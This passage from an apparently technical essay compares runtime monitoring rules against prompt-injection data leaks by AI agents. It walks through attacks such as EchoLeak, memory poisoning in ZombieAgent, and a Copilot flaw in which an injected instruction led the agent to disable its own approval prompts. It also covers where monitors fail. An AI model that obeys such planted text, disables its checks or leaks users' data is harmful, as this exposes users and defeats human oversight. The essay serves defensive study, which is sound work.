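The new rule is most useful in the first case, where the preloaded names trigger the secret-based rule before the user has asked anything. The new rule takes effect only when the search returns something an outsider could have written, so if Dana asks for a supplier's web address and Copilot finds it in a colleague's message, the answer can include the link. Dongol (2026) models EchoLeak in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* and finds that withdrawing the image request at the first untrusted read stops the leak. However, images from legitimate emails no longer load either.

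In ShadowLeak, both rules take effect at the same point because the mailbox holds both the employee's details and the attacker's instruction. The only difference is that the rule triggered by untrusted content lets the user approve the page visit.

In the GitHub attack, the new rule takes effect one step earlier but intervenes at the same write. Because of the earlier start, a programmer who has an agent fix bugs reported by strangers would get a prompt for every public change, even if the agent never opened a private repository. The secret-based rule would allow all of that work. The new rule is less disruptive for a programmer whose private project contains only trusted code, because it never applies there.

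When saved memories are in the context, the secret-based rule forbids every page visit, while the new rule allows the first one without confirmation. This helps a research agent only a little, because the first page is untrusted, so the agent needs confirmation to open the second.

Neither rule works if the monitor can't detect the send. A monitor that receives only tool calls would miss EchoLeak's image and an upload by a program that the agent installed. The untrusted-content rule also misses some leaks that the secret-based rule would stop. The fake Postmark server secretly copied emails without planting any instruction, so an assistant could open a private file and mail an invoice without triggering the untrusted-content rule.

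Untrusted text can also be present from the start of a chat. In ZombieAgent, ChatGPT saved the attacker's standing instructions to memory and loaded them in later chats. A monitor that treated saved memories as trusted would start those chats as if no untrusted text were present. Dongol's theorem assumes that a new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content, and Dongol notes that this assumption fails when retrieval carries memory across sessions.

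### What the user has to confirm

The word "fresh" in the rule matters because an earlier approval can be used to send a different email. In an example from Dongol, Alice approves a reply, and her approval permits the next email whatever it contains. Before sending the reply, the model obeys an injected instruction and emails private data to the attacker. That email uses up the approval, and Alice's reply never goes out.

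If Alice instead approves the exact recipient and text, the monitor blocks the injected email unless it matches the approved one, but a small leak remains. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected email goes out one step earlier than the planned one would have, so an attacker who can time the steps learns that the private data matches the reply.

The agent must also be unable to change the confirmation setting. Dongol analyzes a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in which an instruction in a source file made the agent edit its own settings to turn off approval prompts and then run a command. A monitor that checked the settings file for approval would have let the command run.

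Even with exact approvals and protected settings, the rule depends on people reading the prompts, and few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous one.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and an outward channel, does not consider the order of the agent's actions. One can check for it from the agent's list of tools before the agent starts, and the result is the same for every run. A mailbox tool alone can supply the first two, since it holds private mail and anyone can send mail to it.

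Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. He writes in his *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of blog entries, that the outward channel is usually the easiest element to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an example. Removing the channel requires no record of what the agent has read, but Dana's assistant could then never send mail, even in a session where it read nothing private and nothing from a stranger.

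Meta built on the trifecta in its *Agents Rule of Two*. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without human approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's outward channel because it includes actions that may leak nothing, such as deleting a file or making a payment.

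Meta's example is a bot that manages email. With only B and C, the bot reads mail only from trusted senders. With only A and C, it has no private data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. With only A and B, it reads everything but can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This last arrangement resembles the untrusted-content rule, but the restriction applies from the start of the session.

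The Rule of Two mostly limits an agent's capabilities, but Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. Meta calls this a one-way switch, and it is the same as the no-send rule with internal systems treated as the secret. Meta gives few details on how to switch safely, and warns that a design that satisfies the Rule of Two can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

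### Requiring both kinds of read

A planted instruction can leak a secret only if the agent has read both the instruction and the secret before it sends. A monitor could therefore wait for both:

G(send → (¬O readSecret ∨ ¬Y O readUntrusted ∨ approved))

Y, for "yesterday", refers to the previous event, so "Y O readUntrusted" means that the agent read untrusted content before the present event. The monitor now stores two bits instead of one. If each kind of event happens once and no two happen at the same time, there are six possible orders.

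| Order of events | Can the instruction leak the secret? | Secret-based rule | Untrusted-content rule | Rule requiring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrusted read, secret read, send | yes | restricts | restricts | restricts |
| secret read, untrusted read, send | yes | restricts | restricts | restricts |
| secret read, send, untrusted read | no | restricts | allows | allows |
| untrusted read, send, secret read | no | allows | restricts | allows |
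| send first, then the reads in either order | no | allows | allows | allows |

The combined rule restricts only the two dangerous orders, while removing one of the trifecta's capabilities from an agent rules out all six possible orders.

In the GitHub example, the combined rule would let the agent fix publicly reported bugs without prompts and let a programmer publish a fix from trusted private code. It saves much less work for an agent that reads mail, because opening the mailbox usually sets both bits at once. If saved memories set the secret bit at the start, the combined rule is the same as the untrusted-content rule.

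The combined rule also needs two sets of labels, and an omission in either can let a leak through. If each set covered 90% of the relevant reads, and the omissions were independent, the monitor would recognize both reads in only 81% of attacks.

Information-flow systems use a finer version of this rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two policies. "Trusted action" permits a call if the agent decided on it in a trusted context, and "permitted flow" permits a send if every recipient is allowed to read the data. *Flowsh* considers requiring a send to satisfy only one of the two. The monitor would then block a send only if untrusted content may have influenced it and some recipient isn't allowed to read the data. The experimental policy in GitHub's Copilot CLI is similar.

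### What ContrAgent measured

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, tested a system called ContrAgent on recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models. ContrAgent turns temporal-logic formulas into automata and checks each call before it runs. Xiao and colleagues say that their AgentDojo results come from a contract requiring reconfirmation before a send that follows an untrusted read. The formula they print for it is

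(¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send

where U means "until". It forbids sending until a confirmation has occurred. It doesn't mention the untrusted read, and a single confirmation would permit every later send, including an injected one.

The check measured on AgentDojo was more selective than this formula. It marked a value as untrusted if the value appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's request. It then blocked an action if its target, such as a payee or an email recipient, was untrusted and absent from a list of legitimate targets for the task. Across all the models, the check reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8% on ordinary tasks. On GPT-4o, attack success fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 72.6% to 71.8%, a difference of one task.

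The false-positive rate is much lower than that of Kekatos and colleagues' approval rules, which flagged 29.3% of benign runs. Much of the difference probably comes from the list of legitimate targets, which Xiao and colleagues took partly from AgentDojo's reference solutions. A monitor on Dana's mail would have no reference solutions to use. Without the list, the untrusted-content rule would presumably have interrupted nearly every send in these runs, because agents in AgentDojo usually read something before they act.

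Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, as when the agent put the attacker's text in its reply. The other 18% used targets that were legitimate in themselves. A second version, with contracts learned from the recorded attacks, reduced attack success to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on the same attacks. Neither test measured how people would respond to a confirmation prompt, because the replay ended each run at the first block.

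### Order rules or labels on data?

The best argument for an order rule is that an attacker can't bypass it by rewording the planted instruction or encoding the stolen data. ContrAgent's check on AgentDojo loses part of this advantage, because it matches values and can't track information that the model has rewritten.

An order rule also works equally well whatever model it supervises. In a customer-service test by Xiao and colleagues, written instructions led a stronger model to refuse 94% of forbidden tasks but a weaker one only 45%. When ContrAgent enforced the rules, the figure was 98% for both. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, enforcing order rules raised compliance to 100%, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks. These rules covered things like identity checks, so the results are evidence that order rules can be enforced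 reliably, not that any particular rule would prevent leaks.

Defenses that rely on models have improved too. In a July 2026 evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious package whose setup instructions have the agent run a program that uploads data. An order rule applied only to the agent's own calls would miss that upload too.

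The best argument for labeling data is that a system can then restrict messages containing the tax figures without restricting the message about lunch, which a rule based only on the order of actions can't do.

SAMOS, described by Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, shows how much depends on where the labels go. It is a gateway between an agent and its MCP servers. Developers label each tool "high" or "low" for the confidentiality of what it reads and writes, and the gateway keeps a label for the session. In the GitHub attack, reading the public issues marks the session as low, and the gateway then blocks the private read. In this case SAMOS enforces another order rule:

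G(readPublic → G ¬readSecret)

This protects the salary before it reaches the model, but a programmer who wanted the agent to consult private code while answering a public issue would have to use a separate session. Ntousakis chose to label tools because labeling individual data is hard at scale. GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private repositories, so it would have to report which kind it had opened or be split into two tools. The only evidence for SAMOS is this one worked case, which doesn't measure how many attacks it blocks or how much work it interrupts.

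*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* labels the data itself for both trust and confidentiality. Its FIDES design can keep a stranger's email out of the planning model's context. The context then stays trusted, so the agent can still send data after reading content that would have triggered the untrusted-content rule.

Keeping the email away from the planning model isn't enough without the labels. In Dongol's example, a second model with no tools reads the untrusted text and writes an answer that the agent was going to send anyway. An injection makes the second model quote the user's private notes in that answer. Labels that record what went into the answer would block it, but they would also block a legitimate reply that drew on the notes.
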